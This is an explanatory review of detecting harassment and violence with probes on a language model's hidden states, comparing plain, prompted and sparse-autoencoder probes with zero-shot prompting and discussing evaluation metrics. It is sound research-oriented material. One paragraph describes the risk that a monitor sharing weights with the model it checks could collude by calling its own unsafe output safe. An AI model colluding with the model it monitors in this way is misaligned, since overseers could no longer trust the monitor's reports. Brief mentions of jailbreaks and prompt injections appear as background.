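# Activation-based content moderation: detecting harassment and violence from a language model's internal representations

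## What a moderation probe is and how it is judged

Activation-based content moderation detects restricted text, such as harassment or violence, from the numbers a language model computes while processing the text. Most automated moderation works from words alone. A classifier labels a message, or a developer asks a language model to judge it and acts on the answer. In the activation-based approach, the developer instead trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's intermediate calculations. A chatbot has to perform those calculations anyway, so a probe can add very little computation. Its accuracy is harder to establish because the result depends on the texts, the measure and the methods it is compared with.

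### From a sentence to a list of numbers

*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, by Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI, explains its method with the sample passage "Bob punches Joe." A language model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. For each token, a layer computes an adjustment from that token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one token after one layer is a hidden state, or activation. If each word in the sample is one token, the 32 layers produce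 96 hidden states, which contain nearly 400,000 numbers.

In these models, the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "Bob punches Joe", the hidden state at "Bob" therefore cannot reflect the punch, but the one at "Joe" can reflect the whole sentence, including who hit whom. This makes the last token's hidden state a natural input for a probe.

### Building a probe

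Building a probe starts with people labelling each passage in a collection of texts by whether it contains violence. The probe is trained on these labels, including any mistaken ones. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. It reports that imprecise instructions make annotators rely on their own judgment, which leaves the classifier with inconsistent data, so the team held regular sessions to settle ambiguous cases. The probe's builder sets aside part of the labelled collection for testing.

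Next, the builder runs every text through the model and saves the hidden states, keeping the model's weights frozen (unchanged). The builder also has to choose how to format the text. Tillman and Mossing wrap "Bob punches Joe" as a user's message to ChatGPT, whereas Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, feeds in the bare text so that different versions of a model process identical tokens.

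A probe usually draws on one layer, but there is no agreement on which one to use. Tillman and Mossing tried several and settled on a layer about three quarters of the way up. Tsatsos tried all of them, and for Llama-3.1-8B the best layer varied between 12 and 23 depending on which prompts were in the training set. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, use the final layer and don't test the others. When reading results, it matters that the layer was chosen using only training data, because picking the best layer on the test set makes the probe look better than it is.

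A message of 300 tokens has 300 hidden states at the chosen layer, which the builder has to pool into the single vector the classifier needs. Khatri and colleagues keep only the last token's vector, while Tsatsos averages the last eight. Another option is to take the largest value of each coordinate across the message. Averaging can dilute a single threat in a long message, but using the last token helps only if the model has carried information about the threat forward to that token. In Tillman and Mossing's tests, the last token worked best. Averaging over the whole passage did substantially worse, and taking the maximum of raw activations also lowered performance.

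The rest is ordinary statistics. Call the pooled vector x. Tsatsos first standardises it, shifting and rescaling every coordinate to have mean zero and standard deviation one across the training texts. Otherwise the coordinates that happen to run to large numbers could swamp the rest. The probe's score is

s = w · x + b

where w holds one weight per coordinate, w · x is the sum of each weight times its coordinate, and b is an offset. Logistic regression turns the score into an estimated probability that the text violates the rule:

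p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + α‖w‖²

over N training texts, with yᵢ equal to 1 for a violating text and 0 for a permitted one. The sum grows when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term, whose strength α the builder sets, keeps the weights small. Nothing in this is peculiar to moderation: *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the same objective to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

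The penalty on large weights helps prevent overfitting. Tsatsos trains on 450 prompts, and a Llama probe has 4,096 weights, enough to fit almost any labelling of those prompts, even a random one. Tillman and Mossing found that a heavy penalty worked best for raw activations. Geometrically, w defines a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the score measures how far along that direction a text lies. Differences between texts at right angles to w do not affect the score.

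The final step is to choose a threshold score above which a text counts as a violation. The default is zero, where p is one half. It is better to choose the threshold using data that resemble the texts the probe will classify, because a threshold chosen on different data can miss most violations. Tsatsos set a threshold at which the probe caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a collection whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). With the same threshold, the probe caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench, depending on the model.

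Some probes are nonlinear. Khatri and colleagues train a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million parameters, where a linear probe on the same kind of vector needs 4,097. Their experiment can't establish their conclusion that safety information sits in the hidden states "in linearly separable form", because a six-layer network can separate classes that no weighted sum could. Other variants change the probe's input. Prompted probing asks the model a question about the passage before applying the probe, and sparse autoencoders re-express the hidden states as a small number of active features.

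### The rival methods

The simplest alternative to a probe is to ask a general model about the passage. Tillman and Mossing place the passage in a template, ask whether it contains violence, and compare the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The difference is a continuous score, so they can use it to rank passages, as they can with a probe's score. This method needs no labelled data, but it needs an extra run of the model over the passage and the question.

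A guard model is a language model that its developers have fine-tuned specifically for moderation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a typical case. The model receives a safety policy, a list of categories and the conversation, then generates a label (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category. For a chatbot's reply, it also classifies whether the reply is a refusal. The team trained the model on more than 1.19 million examples. Probes are meant to avoid effort on that scale by training on hundreds or thousands.

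Markov and colleagues built a classifier that falls between a guard model and a probe. They took a small GPT model and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with eight small classifiers, one per category. Structurally, this is close to a set of probes on the last layer. But training also changed the GPT model underneath, so the resulting system can only moderate, whereas a probe leaves the chatbot intact. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), who work for a vendor of moderation tools, sort the commercial field into services from model providers, fine-tuned text classifiers of the BERT type, and large language models acting as judges. All of these work from the text and don't use the chatbot's hidden states.

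Text-only baselines serve mainly as a check. Tsatsos represents each prompt by its word counts, with more weight on words that are rare across the collection (TF-IDF), and fits the same logistic regression to them. This classifier can't distinguish "Bob punches Joe" from "Joe punches Bob", because the word counts are identical. If it matches a probe on a benchmark, there is little reason to think the probe's success there came from anything beyond vocabulary.

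### Posts, requests and replies

Moderation can apply to posts people write for each other, requests users send to a chatbot, or the chatbot's replies. The same words can call for different treatment in each setting. "Nobody would miss you, freak" is harassment when it appears under a stranger's photograph. "Write twenty messages that will make my old flatmate afraid to go outside" is a request for help with harassing someone, though it contains no abuse. The reply to that request might be twenty abusive messages or a polite refusal. A probe trained to detect text that contains harassment may therefore miss the request, and one trained on harmful requests may miss the insult.

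Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, compared the harmfulness of prompts with that of the replies they drew. They put about 6,000 prompts to seven open models. Another model, whose labels they checked against two human annotators, judged whether each reply complied with a malicious intent. About 53% of the prompts carried a malicious label, but only 3.66% of the 41,944 replies were harmful, and the two labels agreed on 50.46% of pairs. This low agreement somewhat overstates the mismatch, because more than four fifths of the "malicious" prompts came from collections of prompt injections, texts written to override a chatbot's instructions, and an injection need not ask for anything harmful. The variation between models is stronger evidence that a label on the request alone can't predict which model will reply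 harmfully, since only 18 of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one model drew one from all seven.

Studies nevertheless mix these objects. Markov and colleagues released a labelled dataset of web text and model-generated passages, which is most naturally read as a test of free-standing text. The Qwen team uses it to test prompt classification, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which describes another guard model, lists its 1,680 items under "prompt harmfulness". Khatri and colleagues report results on BeaverTails, where published guard scores concern the harmfulness of replies, alongside results on AEGIS 2.0, where they concern requests, and they point out this difference. Tillman and Mossing's passages include both single prompts and whole conversations. In one of their examples, a user asks for a story in which one Harry Potter character stabs another, and the chatbot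 declines. Annotators could reasonably label that passage as violent or non-violent, and a probe's measured accuracy depends on which label they chose.

In its current moderation guide, OpenAI says the service returns separate scores for the request and the reply. It also warns developers that a refusal discussing harmful content may trigger a flag.

### What counts as harassment and violence

Markov and colleagues define harassment as content that "may be used to torment or annoy individuals in real life", or that makes harassment more likely. They define violence as content that "depicts or shows support for physical violence", and grade it so that threats, expressions of support and extremely graphic violence count as undesired, but neutral depictions in context do not. Abuse aimed at people because of their group identity is a separate category, hate. One text can carry several labels.

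OpenAI has since reworded both definitions. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes harassment as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target", which is partly circular, and adds a subcategory for harassment that includes violence or serious harm. Violence is now content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", with no stated exception for neutral depictions. "Bob punches Joe" seems to qualify under the new wording, though it was arguably exempt as a neutral depiction under the old one. Other developers define the categories differently. Qwen3Guard's policy places harassment under "Unethical Acts", alongside discrimination and misinformation, and its violence category covers both depictions of violence and instructions for committing it.

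Fiction is the standard hard case. Markov and colleagues say their scheme would label "I will kill you" as violence, though they accept that the sentence may be unobjectionable in a novel. The label records what the text contains, and the application's developer has to decide whether that matters. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the classifier gives a frame from a war film a violence score above 0.8. A thriller publisher would presumably act on that score differently from a school.

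The 2022 scheme permits neutral descriptions of terrible violence, such as those in news reports, but the newer wording, read literally, does not. Quoted abuse is also hard to classify, because a person who reports a threat or criticises a slur often has to repeat it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) treats this problem as a failure to distinguish using a phrase from mentioning it, and cites earlier research in which a comment about deleting an abusive comment was itself classed as toxic. Markov and colleagues exempt quotation for commentary, but they state the exemption only under hate, so annotators have to decide for themselves whether it applies to harassment.

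### Measuring a classifier

Every measure in this field starts from four counts. A violating text that the classifier flags is a true positive (TP), and one that it misses is a false negative (FN). A permitted text that it flags is a false positive (FP), and one that it passes is a true negative (TN). Then:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are right
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of violations caught
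- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of permitted texts flagged
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is of little use here because violations are rare, so a classifier that flags nothing will score very well. For example, the two human annotators in Mishra and colleagues' check of 1,050 replies agreed 92.57% of the time. But one marked 161 replies as harmful and the other 103, and these figures imply that both marked the same reply as harmful in only 93 cases. If we treat one annotator's labels as the truth and the other's as a classifier's output, the F1 is about 0.70. Automated systems that report a higher F1 are sometimes matching one person's judgments more closely than a second careful person would.

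Unlike F1, AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen violating text scores above a randomly chosen permitted one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. This makes it convenient for comparing methods whose scores lie on different scales. But it gives weight to every possible threshold, including those that would flag half of all traffic and that no platform would use. Some studies therefore report recall at a fixed false positive rate, which is the share of violations the classifier catches when the threshold is set to flag, say, 1% of permitted texts. Others, including Markov and colleagues, report AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Guessing gives an AUPRC of roughly the share of violations in the data, not 0.5. Mishra and colleagues prefer AUPRC and F1 to AUROC for their replies because so few of them are harmful.

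To see how much the rarity of violations matters, suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages, 1% of which violate its rules, and its classifier has 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Permitted | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 9,000 out of 18,900, or about 48%, and F1 is 0.62. More than half of the flagged messages are permitted, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one permitted message in a hundred. On a benchmark that is half violations and half permitted texts, the same classifier's precision rises to 99% and its F1 to 0.94. AUROC would be the same in both settings.

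Real violation rates are often below 1%. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, Markov and colleagues found harassment in 0.55% of texts and violence in 0.48%. At that harassment rate, about a third of the flags from the classifier above would be correct. On Facebook, violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of what people viewed in the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The same report puts Facebook's enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct, at around 91%. That figure covers Meta's whole enforcement process across many policies, so it isn't a direct benchmark for a single classifier, but it suggests that 48% precision is far below what a large platform would accept for removing posts. To reach 90% precision at a 1% violation rate without losing recall, the classifier's false positive rate would have to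 drop from 1% to about 0.1%.

The rarity of violations also affects the default threshold. Tillman and Mossing follow the common practice of training probes on equal numbers of violating and permitted passages, which in effect sets the prior probability of a violation at one half. If only one message in a hundred violates, and the probe's probabilities are otherwise accurate, its score would have to be lower by about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 99) for p to be the actual probability of a violation.

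Small test sets make low false positive rates hard to measure. Tillman and Mossing's test set for violence has 300 permitted passages, so a false positive rate of 1% means three wrongly flagged passages, and a rate of 0.1% means less than one.

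## A controlled test on expert-labelled harassment and violence

Tillman and Mossing tested probes on harassment and violence as separate categories, and compared them with asking the model directly. They used the same passages and model for every method, so a difference in results between two methods can't come from a change of benchmark.

### The passages and the model

The passages come from a collection that OpenAI uses to evaluate moderation. Experts labelled 2,610 of them by hand for each of several kinds of restricted content. Tillman and Mossing chose harassment and violence because these had relatively many positive examples. The passages are in English and other languages, and are often hundreds of tokens long. They include isolated prompts, conversations, and fragments that begin or end mid-message.

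A fifth of the collection, 522 passages, served as the test set. Of these, 149 contain harassment and 222 contain violence. If the other passages have the same mix, about 600 examples of harassment and 890 of violence were available for training. Tillman and Mossing balanced each training set but not the test set. Harassment and violence are still far more common in the test set than in the live traffic that Markov and colleagues sampled, where each category made up about one text in 200.

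The model was an earlier snapshot of ChatGPT-4o, the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. For comparison, Tillman and Mossing used the same methods to spot the model's wrong answers to short factual questions and to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones.

### Asking, probing, and doing both

The baseline is the direct question to the model, known as zero-shot prompting because the model sees no labelled examples. For "Bob punches Joe", the template opens with an instruction to evaluate whether the following passage contains violence and to answer "Yes" or "No". The passage comes next, between two tags, and then the question "Does the passage contain violence?" The score is

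s = ℓ(Yes) − ℓ(No)

where ℓ is the logit, the number a model assigns to a possible next token before converting these numbers to probabilities. The difference equals the logarithm of P(Yes)/P(No).

If the passage is a conversation, Tillman and Mossing convert it to ordinary text, replacing the special markers that normally separate speakers with the labels "User:" and "Assistant:". They then put the whole exchange in a single user message as material to judge.

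For a plain probe, the input is only the passage in chat format, and the probe uses the hidden state at the last token. Because the input doesn't ask about violence, the probe depends on whatever the model happens to compute about violence before generating a reply.

Prompted probing combines the two. Tillman and Mossing give the model the passage and the question, then train a probe on the hidden state at the last token, where the model is about to answer, instead of using the answer itself. They hypothesize that the question makes the model gather what it has computed about violence into that hidden state.

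The zero-shot question works much like prompted probing. In a standard transformer, each logit is a weighted sum of the values in the final hidden state (after a rescaling step), so the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit is also a weighted sum. The zero-shot score is therefore in effect a linear probe whose weights came from the model's general training. Prompted probing instead fits the weights to the experts' labels, and it can use an earlier layer.

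Tillman and Mossing also tried linear artificial tomography (LAT), which Zou and colleagues proposed in 2023. LAT finds a direction in the hidden states almost without labels. It subtracts the prompted hidden states of the training passages from one another in pairs and finds the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. A passage's score is its position along that direction. The method does not determine which end of the direction corresponds to "violent", so Tillman and Mossing used the training labels to choose.

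### One pass for many categories

A moderation service usually checks each message for many categories, so the position of the question matters. The template above names the category both before and after the passage. Tillman and Mossing also wrote a suffix-only version, which starts with the passage ("Bob punches Joe"), closes it with a tag, and then gives the instruction and the question.

Each hidden state reflects only the text up to that point. A category name such as "violence" placed before the passage can therefore affect every hidden state in the passage, and changing it to "harassment" means computing them all again. When the category appears only after the passage, the passage's hidden states are the same for every category, so the service can compute them once, store the intermediate results, and run each short question from there.

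Suppose the passage has P tokens, the instructions have I tokens, and there are N categories. Counting tokens as a rough measure of computation, the two templates cost

- prefix and suffix: N × (P + I)
- suffix only: P + N × I

For a 300-token passage and ten categories with 40 tokens of instructions each, suffix-only prompting processes 700 tokens, compared with 3,400 if the passage is reprocessed for every category. The saving grows with the length of the passage. Suffix-only prompting still takes more compute than a plain probe, because flattening a conversation changes its tokens, so the hidden states from the original chat can't be reused.

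Suffix-only prompting takes less compute than the fuller template and improved on the plain probe almost as much, so Tillman and Mossing used it for their main results. They describe the zero-shot baseline as using the fuller template, which would put prompted probing at a slight disadvantage.

### Probing sparse features

The remaining method needs no question, but it needs a second network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rewrite each hidden state h as a short list of active features drawn from a very large dictionary:

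z = TopK(W h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

The matrix W turns the hidden state h into one number per feature, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. D then computes an approximation ĥ from these numbers, and training adjusts all the weights to bring ĥ close to h. Tillman and Mossing's SAE has about 512,000 features, of which 64 are active at each token. They trained it on hidden states from 136 billion tokens of the base GPT-4o's training text, then on 7.7 billion tokens of chat-formatted conversations with ChatGPT-4o. The training required no moderation labels, and they didn't select the text for relevance to harassment or violence.

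To build the classifier, they compute the features at every token and take each feature's maximum over the passage. They then average these maxima separately over the violating and the permitted training passages, and keep the 1,000 features whose two averages differ most. A logistic regression on the maxima of those features gives the score.

At this stage they replace TopK with a fixed threshold, set so that on average 64 features per token still pass it. The classifier can then compute only the 1,000 features it needs, because checking a feature against a threshold doesn't require the values of all the others, as TopK does.

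Taking the maximum across tokens suits features better than raw hidden states. Suppose the dictionary contains a feature for physical blows. It would be active at "punches", and the maximum would preserve that activation even if the feature had faded by "Joe". The coordinates of a raw hidden state usually have no individual meaning. Taking the maximum of each coordinate separately combines values from different tokens, and the resulting vector may not resemble any token's hidden state. In the experiments, max pooling was crucial for SAE probes but harmful for probes on raw hidden states.

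The number of features made surprisingly little difference. About 1,000 features worked best for every training set size, but with the largest training set, ten were enough for a competitive harassment classifier.

### Which methods came out ahead

Tillman and Mossing present their AUROC scores as curves, plotted against the number of positive training examples. Their written conclusions give the order of the methods and treat harassment and violence alike:

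| Method | Extra computation in use | With few labels | With many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot question | A pass over passage and question | Strong, and needs no labels | Probes can overtake it |
| Plain probe, last token | Almost none | Furthest behind prompted probing | Can beat the question |
| Prompted probe | A pass over passage and question | Best of the trained probes | Level with SAE probing |
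| SAE probe, maximum over tokens | Features at every token | Behind prompted probing | Level with prompted probing |
| LAT | A pass over passage and question | Close to prompted probing in places | Below the question |

LAT never beat the zero-shot question, and where labels were scarcest, prompted probing did about as well as LAT. A developer with only a handful of labelled passages therefore has little reason to train anything. Training a probe becomes more worthwhile with more labels.

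LAT's poor performance contradicts Zou and colleagues' finding that it works better than asking the model. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the results differ because GPT-4o answers the question better than the Llama 2 models in the earlier study. If so, the benefit of using a model's activations instead of its answer depends on how good the answer is, and the comparison could change again with newer models.

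Adding labelled examples to the prompt did not help either. Tillman and Mossing tried between 1 and 32 examples, and on the moderation tasks the model's answers tended to get worse as they added more. They suspect the cause is the length of the passages, since 32 of them can add up to many thousands of tokens.

The choice of layer affected prompted and plain probes similarly, so both used the layer three quarters of the way up the model.

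Combining the methods improved results almost not at all. On harassment, an SAE probe without a question roughly matched the best combination of SAE features and prompting. A classifier that received both the prompted probe's score and the model's own "Yes" minus "No" score did about as well as the better of the two. Tillman and Mossing infer that prompting and pooled SAE features may capture the same information. On their account, the model represents the violence at various tokens, prompting makes the model gather that information at the end, and pooling gathers it from outside the model.

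The film review results fit this account. With few labels, pooled SAE features did worse on the reviews than the last-token methods, and SAE probing improved when Tillman and Mossing used only the last token. They think the end of a review already sums up its overall sentiment, so the other tokens mostly add noise. Pooling is more useful when a threat appears halfway through a long conversation.

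### New languages and new formats

In a further test, Tillman and Mossing trained on one part of the collection and tested on another. One split separated English from other languages, and the other used the special conversation markers to separate multi-turn conversations from other text. Two categories and two splits give four comparisons.

They judge each probe by its score on unfamiliar passages relative to its score on familiar ones, so a method gets no extra credit for being more accurate on both. By this measure, prompted probing matched or beat the plain probe in all four comparisons, while SAE probing fell below it in two. The difference was clearest between English and other languages, where prompted probes transferred relatively well and SAE probes transferred poorly. The methods differed less when moving between formats.

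The evidence on formats is hard to use because Tillman and Mossing describe the direction of the test inconsistently. In one place they say they trained on conversations and tested on other text, and in another that they trained on single prompts and tested on conversations. Some probes scored higher on the unfamiliar passages, which shows that the two halves of the test set differ in difficulty. Each half is also smaller than the full test set of 522, so modest differences between methods may be due to chance.

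### The advice and how far it carries

Tillman and Mossing consider the zero-shot question a reasonable baseline when a developer has few labels but enough resources to run a second pass over each message. When labels are plentiful and a second pass is practical, they recommend prompted probing because it needs less training data and generalises well. If a second pass is impractical, they recommend SAE probing, provided someone has the resources to train the SAE. If neither option is practical, they recommend using a plain probe and collecting more labels, since the probe's accuracy rises strongly with the size of the training set.

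Tillman and Mossing warn that prompting a monitor to check for unsafe output could trigger collusion if the monitor shares its weights with the model it checks. The prompt reveals the check, so the model might learn to call its own unsafe output safe. A probe that runs on the original hidden states doesn't give the model this cue. They saw no sign of collusion in their tests, but those tests gave the model no strong incentive to collude.

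The advice leaves out the strongest alternative, a fine-tuned model, which Tillman and Mossing did not train for comparison. They report anecdotally that a much smaller moderation model matches or slightly exceeds their best methods on these tasks, but it had a different and larger training set, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, these results give a company that can afford a dedicated moderation model no reason to prefer a probe on accuracy alone. They are more relevant to a developer who wants to add a category without training a model for it.

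The zero-shot baseline is probably weaker than it needed to be, as Tillman and Mossing acknowledge. They put little work into the wording of the prompt, and the model had to answer without reasoning first. The template also gives only the category's name, with no definition. "Bob punches Joe" contains violence in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI's 2022 policy arguably exempted it as a neutral depiction. A probe can learn that kind of rule from the experts' labels. Some of the probes' advantage may therefore come from learning OpenAI's policy, and spelling out the policy in the prompt might close part of the gap. Letting a newer model reason first could narrow it further, though reasoning takes more computation and may leave more information in the hidden states for a probe to use.

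The test set is too small to rank methods with similar scores reliably. By the Hanley–McNeil approximation, an AUROC of 0.95 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.025 on the harassment passages and ±0.02 on the violence passages. All the methods were tested on the same passages, so the differences between them are somewhat more certain than these margins imply, but a gap of 0.01 would still be weak evidence that one method is better. Tillman and Mossing also do not describe a separate validation set. If they used test scores to choose the layer, the penalty and the number of features, the probes had a small advantage over the zero-shot question, which had nothing to tune.

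On the other hand, balanced training may have held the probes back when labels were scarce. Tillman and Mossing simulate scarcity by cutting both classes equally, but in practice a team that has found ten examples of a new kind of abuse will have thousands of permitted messages to use as negative examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether extra negatives help, on spam emails and dishonest model answers. With one to ten positive examples, training on all the available negatives (1,750 for spam, 340 for dishonesty) raised the average AUROC of the five best probes over balanced training by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007.

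This suggests, but does not establish, that the plain probe's weakness at the left-hand end of Tillman and Mossing's curves is partly a product of their design. Spam is an easier concept than harassment, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the emails that the model classified correctly when asked. The benefit also only partly carried over when they tested the email probes on spam text messages. There, unbalanced training with one to ten positives raised AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate by about three percentage points.

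### Whether other studies agree about SAE probes

Tillman and Mossing took their SAE method from *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which Anthropic researchers had published the previous October. In that paper, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise prompts about biological weapons. When they took the maximum over all tokens, SAE features did slightly better than raw hidden states on prompts written by a model, but slightly worse on prompts written by people. Bricken and colleagues had also trained their SAE on extra biology text, whereas Tillman and Mossing's SAE got no extra text about harassment or violence.

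Bricken and colleagues' results are mixed, although Tillman and Mossing cite them as evidence that SAE probes generalise poorly. When Bricken and colleagues translated their prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded them in base64 (a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits), the SAE classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw hidden states. Tillman and Mossing found the opposite for languages.

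The broadest comparison is much less favourable to SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary probes improved performance on 113 classification tasks. On average it did not, whether training data were plentiful, scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

Their analysis of pooling bears directly on the moderation results. Using the last token only, SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks. Taking the maximum over all tokens lifted this to 19.6%, much as Tillman and Mossing would have predicted. But the SAE probe was now drawing on the whole text while its rival still had only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore gave the raw hidden states a suitable form of pooling as well, an attention-pooled probe with the score

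s = Σₜ aₜ (v · hₜ)

where hₜ is the hidden state at token t, v is an ordinary set of probe weights, and the weights aₜ are positive and add up to one. The probe learns a second vector, q, and gives more weight to tokens where q · hₜ is large, so it can learn to concentrate on the tokens that matter. When they added this probe to the ordinary methods, and let both sides choose between pooling and the last token, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

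Tillman and Mossing did not try an attention-pooled probe. They pooled raw hidden states only by maximum and by mean, both of which work badly. They therefore recommend SAE probing to developers who can't run a second pass based on a comparison with a probe that uses a single token. An attention-pooled probe on raw hidden states needs no SAE and no question, and it might do as well on harassment and violence.

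The same objection applies to the most encouraging result on toxic language. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, summed each SAE feature over all the tokens of a text, recorded whether each total passed a threshold, and trained a classifier on those binary values. On a multilingual toxicity dataset, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, against 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on raw hidden states, which again used only the last token. Classifiers trained on English lost 15–20% of their F1 on other languages, but the features partly carried over.

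In a March 2025 progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind report testing probes on harmful requests, some of them disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). A plain linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on datasets and jailbreaks that were not in its training data. SAE probes with a few dozen features matched it on data similar to the training data but did distinctly worse on the unseen datasets and jailbreaks. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

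Max pooling gave Smith and colleagues only a small advantage. They think the model already gathers information about harmful intent at the marker that ends the user's message, which leaves little for pooling to recover. This may explain part of the disagreement with Tillman and Mossing. A chatbot has to determine whether a request is harmful before it replies, but it doesn't have to determine whether a long passage contains an insult somewhere, so evidence of the insult may stay scattered among the tokens.

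Two of these studies suggest why SAE probes lose accuracy on new data. First, an SAE reconstructs hidden states imperfectly. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstructions instead of the originals, AUROC fell by about 0.04 to 0.05 on the new data but by less than 0.003 on familiar data, so what the SAE discards seems to matter mainly for generalisation. Second, a feature can be narrower than it looks. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. A feature for English insults could fail in the same way.

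Later research has not settled whether probes work better on raw hidden states or on SAE features. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared the two on malicious prompts from datasets held out of training. Raw hidden states did better on one model and SAE features on another, so the ranking may depend on the model, its SAE, or both. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a toxicity classifier that applies a simple rule to a small set of SAE features, without a trained probe. Some of its features transferred well from English to other languages. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, gives a reason for caution about what SAE features represent. In an artificial setting with known true features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of them, while still accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

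Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, suggest a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts and are most useful for discovering unknown ones. Harassment and violence are known concepts with labelled examples, so on this view a moderation team would benefit more from using an SAE to inspect its data than to detect them. For example, Smith and colleagues found that one of the SAE features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the formatting before training their probes, which helped the plain probe as well as the SAE ones. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to discover a similar problem in a dataset where machine-written text tended to end in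 a full stop and human text in a space. They then found that they could reach the same conclusion without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and looking at where it scored highest.

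## How models represent different kinds of harmful text

Tillman and Mossing trained one probe for harassment and another for violence, but the two probes may not have used different signals. The model might represent harassment and violence separately, or it might mostly represent how harmful a text is in general, and both probes might detect that. A platform that removes harassment but leaves war reporting up needs separate signals. Researchers have looked for them inside open models, with mixed results.

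### One direction or many

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harmful request, including racial hate, weapons and employment scams, on hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each probe learned to separate ten prompts of its kind from ten everyday instructions in the Alpaca dataset. The probes used the output of each layer's attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, because this worked slightly better than the residual stream. Their average accuracy on held-out data was 90%.

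Each layer thus yielded 55 directions, one per probe. To find out how many dimensions they really occupy, Shah and colleagues stacked them into a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much of the stack lies along each of a set of perpendicular axes. The effective rank is the smallest m for which

(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

With τ set to 0.95, the rank was 1 at every layer except the second-to-last, so at those layers a single axis accounted for at least 95% of the total. If the directions all had the same length and the angle between every pair were the same, that angle would be about 18 degrees or less, whereas random directions in a space with this many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

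This looks like strong evidence for a single harm signal, but the design of the experiment favours that result. All the probes used Alpaca instructions as their safe examples. Suppose, as a simplification, that each probe's direction runs from the average safe prompt, μ_safe, to the average prompt of its own category, μₖ. With μ̄ as the average over all the harmful prompts,

wₖ ≈ μₖ − μ_safe = (μ̄ − μ_safe) + (μₖ − μ̄)

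The first bracket is the same for every category and contains everything that separates these harmful questions from Alpaca instructions, including format and subject matter. If it is much larger than the second bracket, the 55 vectors will point in nearly the same direction, no matter how well the model distinguishes one harm from another.

Categories can still be distinguished when the rank is 1. Two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.95 differ by a vector of length √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 0.32. To tell weapons from racial hate, a builder can train a probe directly on those two classes, which cancels the component they share. In Tillman and Mossing's data, violent passages without harassment could serve as negative examples for the harassment probe, so its training favored separating the two.

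Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction w from the hidden states,

x′ = x − ((x · w) / (w · w)) w

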